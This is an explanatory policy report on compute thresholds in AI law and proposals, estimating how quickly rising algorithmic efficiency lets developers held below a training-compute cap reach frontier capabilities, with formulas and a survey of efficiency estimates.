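# How rising algorithmic efficiency weakens compute limits on AI developers

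## What a compute limit is and whom it shuts out

A compute limit is a rule that applies when training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The rule may require the developer to report the training run, obtain a licence for it, or stop. The European Union and three US states have enacted milder rules of this kind for developers of the largest models. Some researchers want governments to use a compute limit to halt the most advanced training. A government that wanted to keep frontier AI (the most capable models) inside one national project could also use a limit to shut out other developers. Any such use is harder because, on most estimates, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year.

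### Training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as a computer works through a body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), by contrast, measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

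Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure in several of the laws below, would need about 530,000 A100s for a week, or 44,000 for twelve weeks. Real runs need more because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Newer, faster chips reduce the number, but a run of this size still needs a very large installation.

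Lawmakers and researchers differ on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, because later adjustments (fine-tuning) usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat them many times. The California and New York statutes also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital of the EU's AI Act takes the same approach. The choice probably matters more now than it did in 2024, because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

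Governments care about the number of operations because it has tracked what models can do. Researchers have found mathematical relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions, falls predictably as training compute, data and parameters increase. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. But Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power in initial training continues to improve capabilities, even as other sources of improvement grow.

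### Why governments chose it as a handle

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists has few things to measure, because a model's abilities can't be tested until it has been trained. But a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's technical secrets. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

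Large runs are hard to hide as well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that favours stopping frontier development. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips. Once trained, a model can run on a cluster of only a few GPUs. A government therefore has the best chance of detecting the work and stepping in during training.

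Legal and policy scholars who support compute thresholds have mostly supported them as a filter. Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it to pick out models for closer inspection, and they argue that it generally should not determine on its own what a developer must then do. They would allow precautionary measures at a threshold if regulators can lift them later. Their argument gives much less support to a rule that permanently shuts out a developer because its training run exceeded a threshold.

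### Operations, hardware and money

A legal cap on operations, a legal cap on hardware, or the price may stop a developer from training a frontier model. Discussions of "compute limits" often don't distinguish between these, though they work differently.

A cap on operations applies to the training run, whatever equipment the developer uses. A cap on hardware applies to the chips that a developer may hold, or may hold without supervision, so it restricts the speed of training more than the total number of operations. A developer with 1,000 A100s running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations. A developer who is willing to wait can therefore complete a large training run under a hardware cap, unless the law caps operations too. The 2023 US executive order set one threshold for the operations in a training run and another for the capacity per second of a computing cluster,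 which applied even if the developer merely possessed the cluster. The regime that Barnett describes also combines the two approaches. States would ban training runs above a threshold and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, so that inspectors could enforce the ban.

Cost limits developers even without a law. Companies that train at 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a supporting statement reproduced in the California Legislature's analysis of that state's bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and European rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising ability to keep going at the frontier. Money is therefore what limits nearly every developer in the world today, and a legal cap at 10^26 would not affect them until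 they could afford to reach it.

Cheaper chips lower the cost barrier but do not loosen a cap on operations. A better training method weakens all the barriers at once, because the developer needs fewer operations, and therefore less hardware and money, to train the same model.

### The limits in law and the limits on paper

A limit that triggers a report and one that forbids training can use the same compute threshold but differ in almost every other way. The table gives the main figures and their status in December 2026.

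| Rule | Operations | What happens above the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of "high impact capabilities"; duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Duty to notify the government and share safety-test results | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
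| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus a filed disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| International agreement proposed by MIRI researchers (2025) | 10^24 | Ban on training | Proposal only |

The European threshold remained at 10^25 after a recent round of amendments, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's display of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Crossing the threshold creates a presumption about the model and imposes duties on the developer, who may continue training. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The American executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

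California's law is the fullest American example. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer that meets these duties can train a model of any size.

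New York's law comes nearest to a prohibition, at least in its wording. The New York State Senate's text of the amended act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the developer pays a share of the regulator's costs. This is a registration requirement that any firm willing to file and pay can meet. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 27 March 2026 and describes the amended act as close to California's law in many respects.

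Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the act's requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states imposes. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance with the act but cannot decide whether the company may train a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

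There is less federal regulation. According to CSIS, the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government access to their models before release. The same month, the government barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but that directive restricted access to finished models and did not limit training. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override the state laws for three years.

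No existing law, then, excludes private developers from frontier training, though such exclusion has been proposed. Under the proposed MIRI agreement, the strictest scheme in the table, governments would instead ban training above the cap for everyone, including themselves, and verify each other's compliance. A government that wanted to keep frontier AI for its own project would need a ban that exempted that project. Both schemes work only if nobody can build a dangerous or competitive model below the cap.

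### Who would be outside

Suppose the US government merged the leading American companies into one programme and forbade everyone else, the outside developers, to train a model using more than a set number of operations. We can only guess which companies would be included, but CSIS names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the small group whose views regulators already hear most.

Much of that group would be smaller American AI firms and start-ups, but it would also include university researchers. Existing thresholds are meant partly to spare these people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says a high threshold avoids burdening small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities outright. Present law puts duties only on the largest developers. An excluding limit under a national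 project would instead restrict the smaller ones and let the largest continue.

Open-weight developers would pose a particular problem for such a project because they publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download and run. If even one of them released a model above the capability level that the government hoped to reserve, it would give everyone that capability, and the government could not recall the copies.

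Foreign laboratories would be outside the programme and mostly outside the law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to a model trained and released only in another jurisdiction, such as China. An American cap on operations would therefore not bind a Chinese company working at home. Unless its own government signs an agreement like MIRI's, such a company is limited only by the price of chips and its access to them. The present thresholds also miss some serious foreign competitors whose models do reach the American market. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

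### How large the largest runs are

Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Kumar and Manning put the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and cite growth in frontier training compute of four to five times a year. If that pace had held for three more years, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use roughly 3 to 6 × 10^27 operations, though shortages of chips, power or money could have kept the true figure lower.

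Counts of actual models are a weaker guide. Using the research group Epoch AI's database, CSIS found three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning, using Epoch's estimates a year earlier, counted about thirty above 10^25. The number of models that have ever passed a compute threshold cannot fall, so the two counts must use different selections of models or revised estimates. The three models above 10^26 all date from 2025, which suggests that the later count misses newer models whose developers disclose too little for an estimate.

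By the extrapolated figure, the largest current runs use 30 to 60 times as much compute as a cap of 10^26 would allow, and several thousand times as much as MIRI's cap of 10^24 would. Gemini Ultra used fifty times as much as MIRI's cap would allow.

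## The argument that the limit expires, and its arithmetic

People who argue that a compute limit expires accept that it would at first hold outside developers far below the frontier. They expect the gap to close because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. A developer limited to 10^26 operations can train a better model every year without breaking the rule, and eventually one as good as the models the government meant to keep it from having.

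Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the general form of this argument for developers whose only barrier is money. As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less to train, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, applied the same reasoning to the chips that inspectors would have to watch under a treaty. Barnett counts rising efficiency among the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. It undermines both conditions that he says a training threshold depends on: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and the models developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous.

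Scher, Thiergart and Barnett consider a ban that applies to everyone. The same arithmetic applies if a government exempts its own project, but the argument then needs another step, because the project will have advanced further by the time outsiders reach its earlier level.

### The five premises

For a government that wants to keep outside developers away from the frontier, the argument runs as follows.

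1. The training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year. "How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls" tests this premise, and "Gains from reasoning training and longer running time" extends the test to capability that developers add after pre-training.
2. The fall holds at budgets that outside developers can muster, as well as in the largest runs. "Whether small training budgets get the same gains" tests this.
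3. Outside developers can obtain the methods and data behind the fall. "What outside developers lose if the frontier is closed to them" tests this.
4. The limit, and the compute that outsiders hold, do not shrink to match. "Keeping a limit effective as efficiency rises" tests this.
5. Reaching yesterday's frontier defeats the purpose of the exclusion. "Whether outside developers catch up or only reach old levels" tests this.

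Together, the first four premises imply that an outsider will eventually reach any capability that exists today, and they allow a rough estimate of when. The fifth is about what the government wants. If it wants to stop anyone else from building a model that can help make a biological weapon, the policy fails on the date outsiders can build one. That date may matter much less if the government wants to stay ahead.

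### The waiting time

The estimate needs three numbers. C is the training compute that the capability took when it first appeared. B is the compute that the outside developer may use, or can get. The efficiency factor, g, is the number by which the compute needed for that capability is divided each year. After one year the capability takes C/g operations, after two years C/g^2, and after t years C/g^t. The outsider can train the model once that figure has fallen to B. Setting C/g^t equal to B and solving for t gives the waiting time in years:

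t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though a logarithm to any other base gives the same answer.

In this example, a capability first requires 10^26 operations and an outsider is limited to 10^24, a hundredth as much. At g = 3, the requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, 3.7 × 10^24 after three and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. It falls below 10^24 about two months later. The table gives the wait for this developer and for one limited to 10^23 operations.

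| Efficiency factor (g) | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 10^23 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The range is this wide because researchers disagree about g. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a factor of about 3, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a median of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

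The formula depends only on the logarithm of the ratio of C to B, so tightening a limit gains less time than one might expect. Lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 cuts the compute outsiders may use by 90%, but delays the limit's expiry by only 2.1 years at g = 3, or one year at g = 10. Another tenfold cut would add the same delay. Uncertainty about g matters much more at the low end of the range. For the developer with 10^24 operations, the time differs by almost two and a half years between g = 2 and g = 3, but by only about five months between g = 20 and g = 60.

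The delay from a cap runs from the date a capability first appears, which may be long before the government acts. Gemini Ultra used fifty times the compute allowed under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Counting from the end of 2023, a developer working under that cap could match it in mid-2027 at g = 3. At g = 10, the date was late summer 2025, so a government adopting the cap today would be too late to keep that level of capability from anyone. The largest current runs use 30 to 60 times a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A developer held to that cap could match them in 3.1 to 3.7 years at g = 3, or in about 1.5 to 1.8 years at g = 10.

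Scher and Thiergart give a similar example in chips. They estimate that if a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s (the successor to the A100) to train in 2022, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024. If the number needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls ninefold in two years, to about 1,100.

Barnett is more pessimistic about timing. He expects that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. The formula gives a wait that short only if the limit is close to the frontier and g is very high. If outsiders can use a third of the frontier's compute, they reach its present level in about three months at g = 60, but need a year at g = 3. Part of the difference arises because Barnett is writing about a halt, under which any improvement in the models that remain legal counts as a setback.

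### Cheaper chips shorten only some waits

A developer turns money into a model in two stages, and Pilz and colleagues give each a function. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations a given investment i buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines what performance those operations yield. The performance p that a developer gets for its money is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

and both functions improve over time. A cap on operations fixes the quantity between the two stages, so better chips leave the waits in the table unchanged.

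When money is the only barrier, the gains from better algorithms and cheaper computation multiply. If a dollar buys h times as many operations each year as it did the year before, g × h replaces g in the formula. Scher and Thiergart put h at about 1.3. With g = 3, the combined factor is 3.9, and a developer who can afford a hundredth of the original compute waits 3.4 years instead of 4.2. With h = 1.3, better chips alone would take more than 17 years to close the same gap.

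More recent hardware figures are somewhat higher. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At h = 1.49, the wait falls to 3.1 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The figures use the chips' peak speeds, which no real training run achieves.

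One older example shows the two effects together. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by an average factor of at least 3.8 a year, close to the 3.9 that comes from multiplying the two effects, 3 and 1.3. However, image classifiers are much smaller than frontier language models and may not be a good guide to them.

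Many outside developers rent chips, however, so their costs depend on rental rates rather than chip prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rate for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 as demand for AI services outran supply. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs roughly 690,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, so the rent for such a run went from about $1.2 million to $1.6 million in five months. At g = 3, better methods would have made each operation 58% more effective over the same period, but the rise in rent would have left a developer with a fixed budget only about 14% better off.

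The shortage continued. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of Nvidia's November earnings call, customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, even though Nvidia was already shipping a newer platform in volume. For a developer renewing at a higher price, h was below 1, so hardware lengthened the wait. A cost barrier can therefore last longer than the trend in chip prices suggests, at least while the shortage lasts. An outsider's budget can also grow. If investors double it every year, that factor of 2 multiplies g and h and shortens the wait further, though the extra money makes no difference under a cap on operations.

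A cap on hardware falls somewhere in between, and how quickly it weakens depends on its wording. If the law limits the number of chips a developer may hold, each new generation of chips loosens the cap. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. If the law instead limits total operations per second, only better methods weaken the cap.

### When one server is enough

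How small could the outsider be? Eight H100s fit in a single server. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-run job uses perhaps 40% of that. Over a year of about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the server performs

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.2 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. At that price, the eight chips cost a little over $200,000, not counting the rest of the server or the electricity. Renting them for a year at the March 2026 contract price would cost about $165,000. Many small companies and university departments could afford that much.

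A capability that first took 10^26 operations comes within reach of this server after 6.3 years at g = 3, or after 3 years at g = 10. Training takes another year, so the model is finished after 7.3 or 4 years. Outsiders who want it sooner do better to add chips than to run for longer. At g = 3, a two-year run can start about seven and a half months earlier than a one-year run, but it finishes four and a half months later because the developer is committed to older methods.

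Owners of single servers could also pool them. Scher and Thiergart describe how twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each could together do the work of one with 100,000, and they suppose for illustration that this would cost 30% more than training in one place. Twenty owners of single servers who accepted the same penalty would have about 15 times the compute of one. At g = 3, that shortens the wait by two and a half years, to 3.8 years. A regime that leaves small clusters unmonitored therefore has to account for the compute their owners could combine, as well as what each could do alone.

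Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible in the extreme case where a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Few governments could inspect every gaming computer. Suppose a high-end gaming card runs at a sixth of an H100's speed. It would perform about 2 × 10^21 operations in a year, and a capability that first took 10^26 operations would be within its reach after 9.8 years at g = 3, or 4.7 years at g = 10.

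### How fast a limit must fall to stand still

A government could respond by lowering the limit. To keep excluding a capability that first appeared at 10^26 operations, it would have to divide the limit by g every year, because the compute needed for that capability falls by the same factor. At g = 3, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. At g = 10, it would have to fall to 10^23 over the same period, which a single server would reach in a year.

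If the government lowers the limit more slowly than this, the limit still expires, but later. When the limit is divided by s each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of g/s each year, and the waiting time becomes ln(C/B) / ln(g/s), where B is now the limit at the start. For the outsider who starts at 10^24 and wants a capability that first took 10^26, with g = 3 and a limit that halves every year, the wait grows from 4.2 years to 11.4. By then the limit would be about 4 × 10^20 operations, which the gaming card could perform in roughly ten weeks.

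A lower limit also covers more developers and means inspecting more machines. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors must monitor more compute over time, or a large amount from the start, to detect training to a given level of capability.

### What the formula assumes

The waiting times above treat g as constant, but it could change. It could rise because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, much algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may automate relatively early. The limit itself could lower g, since researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes. If g is 3 for two years and then drops to 2, the developer with 10^24 operations waits 5.5 years instead of 4.2. If it instead jumps to 10, the wait is 3 years.

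The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this with evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from improvements whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The outsider therefore has to use the g for its own scale. If the largest developers gain threefold a year but a developer at 10^24 gains only twofold, the smaller developer waits 6.6 years.

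The arithmetic also assumes that outsiders gain nothing from stronger models. Pilz and colleagues start with a similar assumption, that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, but then relax it, noting that a developer can also buy access to a stronger model, download one whose maker has released its parameters, or steal one. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Any of these can shorten the wait or remove it.

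Without such help, the waiting time gives the earliest date at which a developer with B operations could succeed, and a real developer may well take longer. It must still find the data and employ people who know how to run the training, and Pilz and colleagues caution that access to large amounts of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. They first assume that every developer has equal access to each efficiency improvement, then drop this assumption because leading companies have grown reluctant to publish their methods. An outsider who learns of each improvement a year late, but otherwise keeps pace, waits one year longer at any value of g.

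## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Estimates of the efficiency factor, g, disagree partly because data are sparse and partly because researchers have measured different things. A method that greatly reduces the compute needed for an old capability doesn't necessarily improve the best models much.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Suppose the first model to pass an exam was trained with 10^25 operations, and a year later another model passes it after training with 2 × 10^24 operations. Catch-up progress on that exam was fivefold over that year. A researcher can measure it using only each model's release date, score and estimated training compute.

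Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods and data to capabilities that no model has yet reached. It is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with models that were never built. Anson Ho gave the example of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Nobody knows how good GPT-4 would have been at ten times the scale with the techniques of its day, so nobody can say exactly how much later techniques added.

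A compute limit expires through catch-up. Frontier progress helps determine how far the leading laboratories have moved on by then.

Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an old score while contributing only modestly to record scores. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start, although the figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's rough estimate. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers.

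Followers also have advantages that leaders lack. They know that the capability is possible, they may learn how the leader achieved it, and they can use distillation. Estimates of catch-up progress normally include the effect of these advantages, so they may be too high for a developer who has lost them.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up is to choose a score on a test and track the compute used to reach it. The researcher finds the first model that reached the score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the efficiency factor, g. If the line falls by one unit a year in base-10 logarithms, g is 10. The researcher repeats this for other scores and takes the mean or median of the results.

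An early estimate came from image recognition. According to Epoch AI, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, applied the method to recent language models. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Using data from 2023 to 2025, he fitted a separate trend for the compute needed to reach each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year. A mean weighted towards the score levels he trusted more gave a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60. Including different sets of compute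 estimates mostly gave falls of between 10-fold and 100-fold per year.

Scher also considers the earlier literature and expects catch-up of about 20-fold, rather than 60-fold, over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By his calculation, Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23. The newer model beat the older one when it reasoned at length before answering. Even the base versions, which lack the extra training for such reasoning, had very similar abilities. An elevenfold fall in that time equals about 46-fold a year. One pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate, but it shows that the compute needed has fallen this fast without developers having to wait for many separate inventions across the field.

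*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies the same approach to a different capability scale, which combines scores from 38 benchmarks. The median tenfold fall in compute per year mentioned earlier is taken across ten overlapping capability bands, each with 6 to 12 models. The paper presents this median as a check on a statistical estimate.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

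The statistical approach uses every model in the data, including those that set no record for cheapness. It begins with a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, and lets the formula improve with the calendar. In Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the formula has this form:

L = E + A / (q_N × N)^α + K / (q_D × D)^β

L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, K, α and β are constants. The time terms q_N and q_D start at 1 and grow exponentially, so after t years q_N = e^(ut) and q_D = e^(vt). A model from a later year therefore performs as if it had more parameters and data than it does.

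The researcher collects the loss, size, data and date of many models, then fits the constants that best reproduce the observed losses. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can reach the same loss with the original compute divided by q_N × q_D. After one year that product is e^(u+v), which is the efficiency factor g.

Ho et al. fitted their formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of roughly 3 a year, with an original 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. After an update to the data, the central estimate stayed the same, but the interval widened to between 2 months and nearly two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year. That range matches the original interval and is much narrower than the revised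 one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with its combined capability score, S, and uses a simpler formula:

S = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers first estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, since any difference in capability within a family should come from compute. The average across three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, was 0.168. With k fixed, they then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The efficiency factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

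The result depends heavily on those twelve models. The original Llama and Llama 2 families give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also tried estimating k from all models at once, which lowered g to between 2.7 and 3.5. This probably understates progress, because larger models also tend to be newer, so the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20, but regression cannot easily separate the effects of compute and methods because the two have improved together.

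*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to estimate how much the time horizon grows with compute when methods stay the same. They then calculated how fast compute would have had to grow to explain the whole rise in time horizons, and subtracted its actual growth. The remainder was a factor of about 3.5 a year, which Ho's later survey rounds to 3. The estimate includes some gains from training after the initial stage, which Ho et al. had left out, but it depends on only two model families.

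### Judgements and newer results

Ho, who led the 2024 study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated in February 2026 that algorithmic progress was about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a rate of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different methods keep producing estimates in that range. He also cites a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the relation between compute and scores among OpenAI's models, he estimates from this comparison that progress was 2- to 5-fold a year.

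Other informal estimates fall between his and the 2024 study's. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, compiled published rates and found that they were usually a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, measured by prediction error and two standard tests. His own overall guess was 6.3. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The newest figure is lower, but it mainly measures the fall in compute needed to run a model, while a developer under a training cap cares about the compute needed to train one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in October into a rate equal to a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. He wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so he relied mainly on the falling compute needed to run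 a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions, and used training estimates only as a cross-check. His finding that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude applies to both kinds of compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide evidence against a fast fall. They used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates based on earlier models still held well for later ones. When the best score at a given budget barely changes, the compute needed to reach that score barely falls, so g is close to 1 on those four benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning, however, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

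This result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall across all capabilities. The reason may be that the boundary levels off as scores approach a ceiling, where better methods can't raise them much. It may also be that the boundary describes the best models at each budget, which may already have been very efficient in the early years, while the other studies start from whichever model reached a score first. Whatever the reason, a government should expect the rate to vary by capability, and shouldn't assume that the compute needed for the capability it worries about falls at the average rate.

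The table sets out the main estimates. The final column mixes statistical intervals with ranges across models, so its entries are not strictly comparable.

| Estimate | Basis | Factor a year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho et al. | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (revised) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Two-step fit | 6 | 1 to 50 |
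| The same paper | Lines through cheapest models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| The same paper | Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Scher, measured | Lines through cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, overall guess | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

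### Few models and absurd outliers

A trend line through the models that used the least compute to reach a given capability may rest on two or three points, so one unusual model can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. But Grok 4 had used a great deal of compute for what it could do, so comparing the two greatly overstates how fast methods improved. A fivefold fall each month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

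Scher's figure of 30,000 for a score of 45 has a similar origin. That line starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less compute. One reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which many people regard as inefficient, accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that objection but still held that such a wide spread between neighbouring scores made the method unreliable, which seems right. The median is therefore more useful than the mean, and 60 is a poor figure to plan around.

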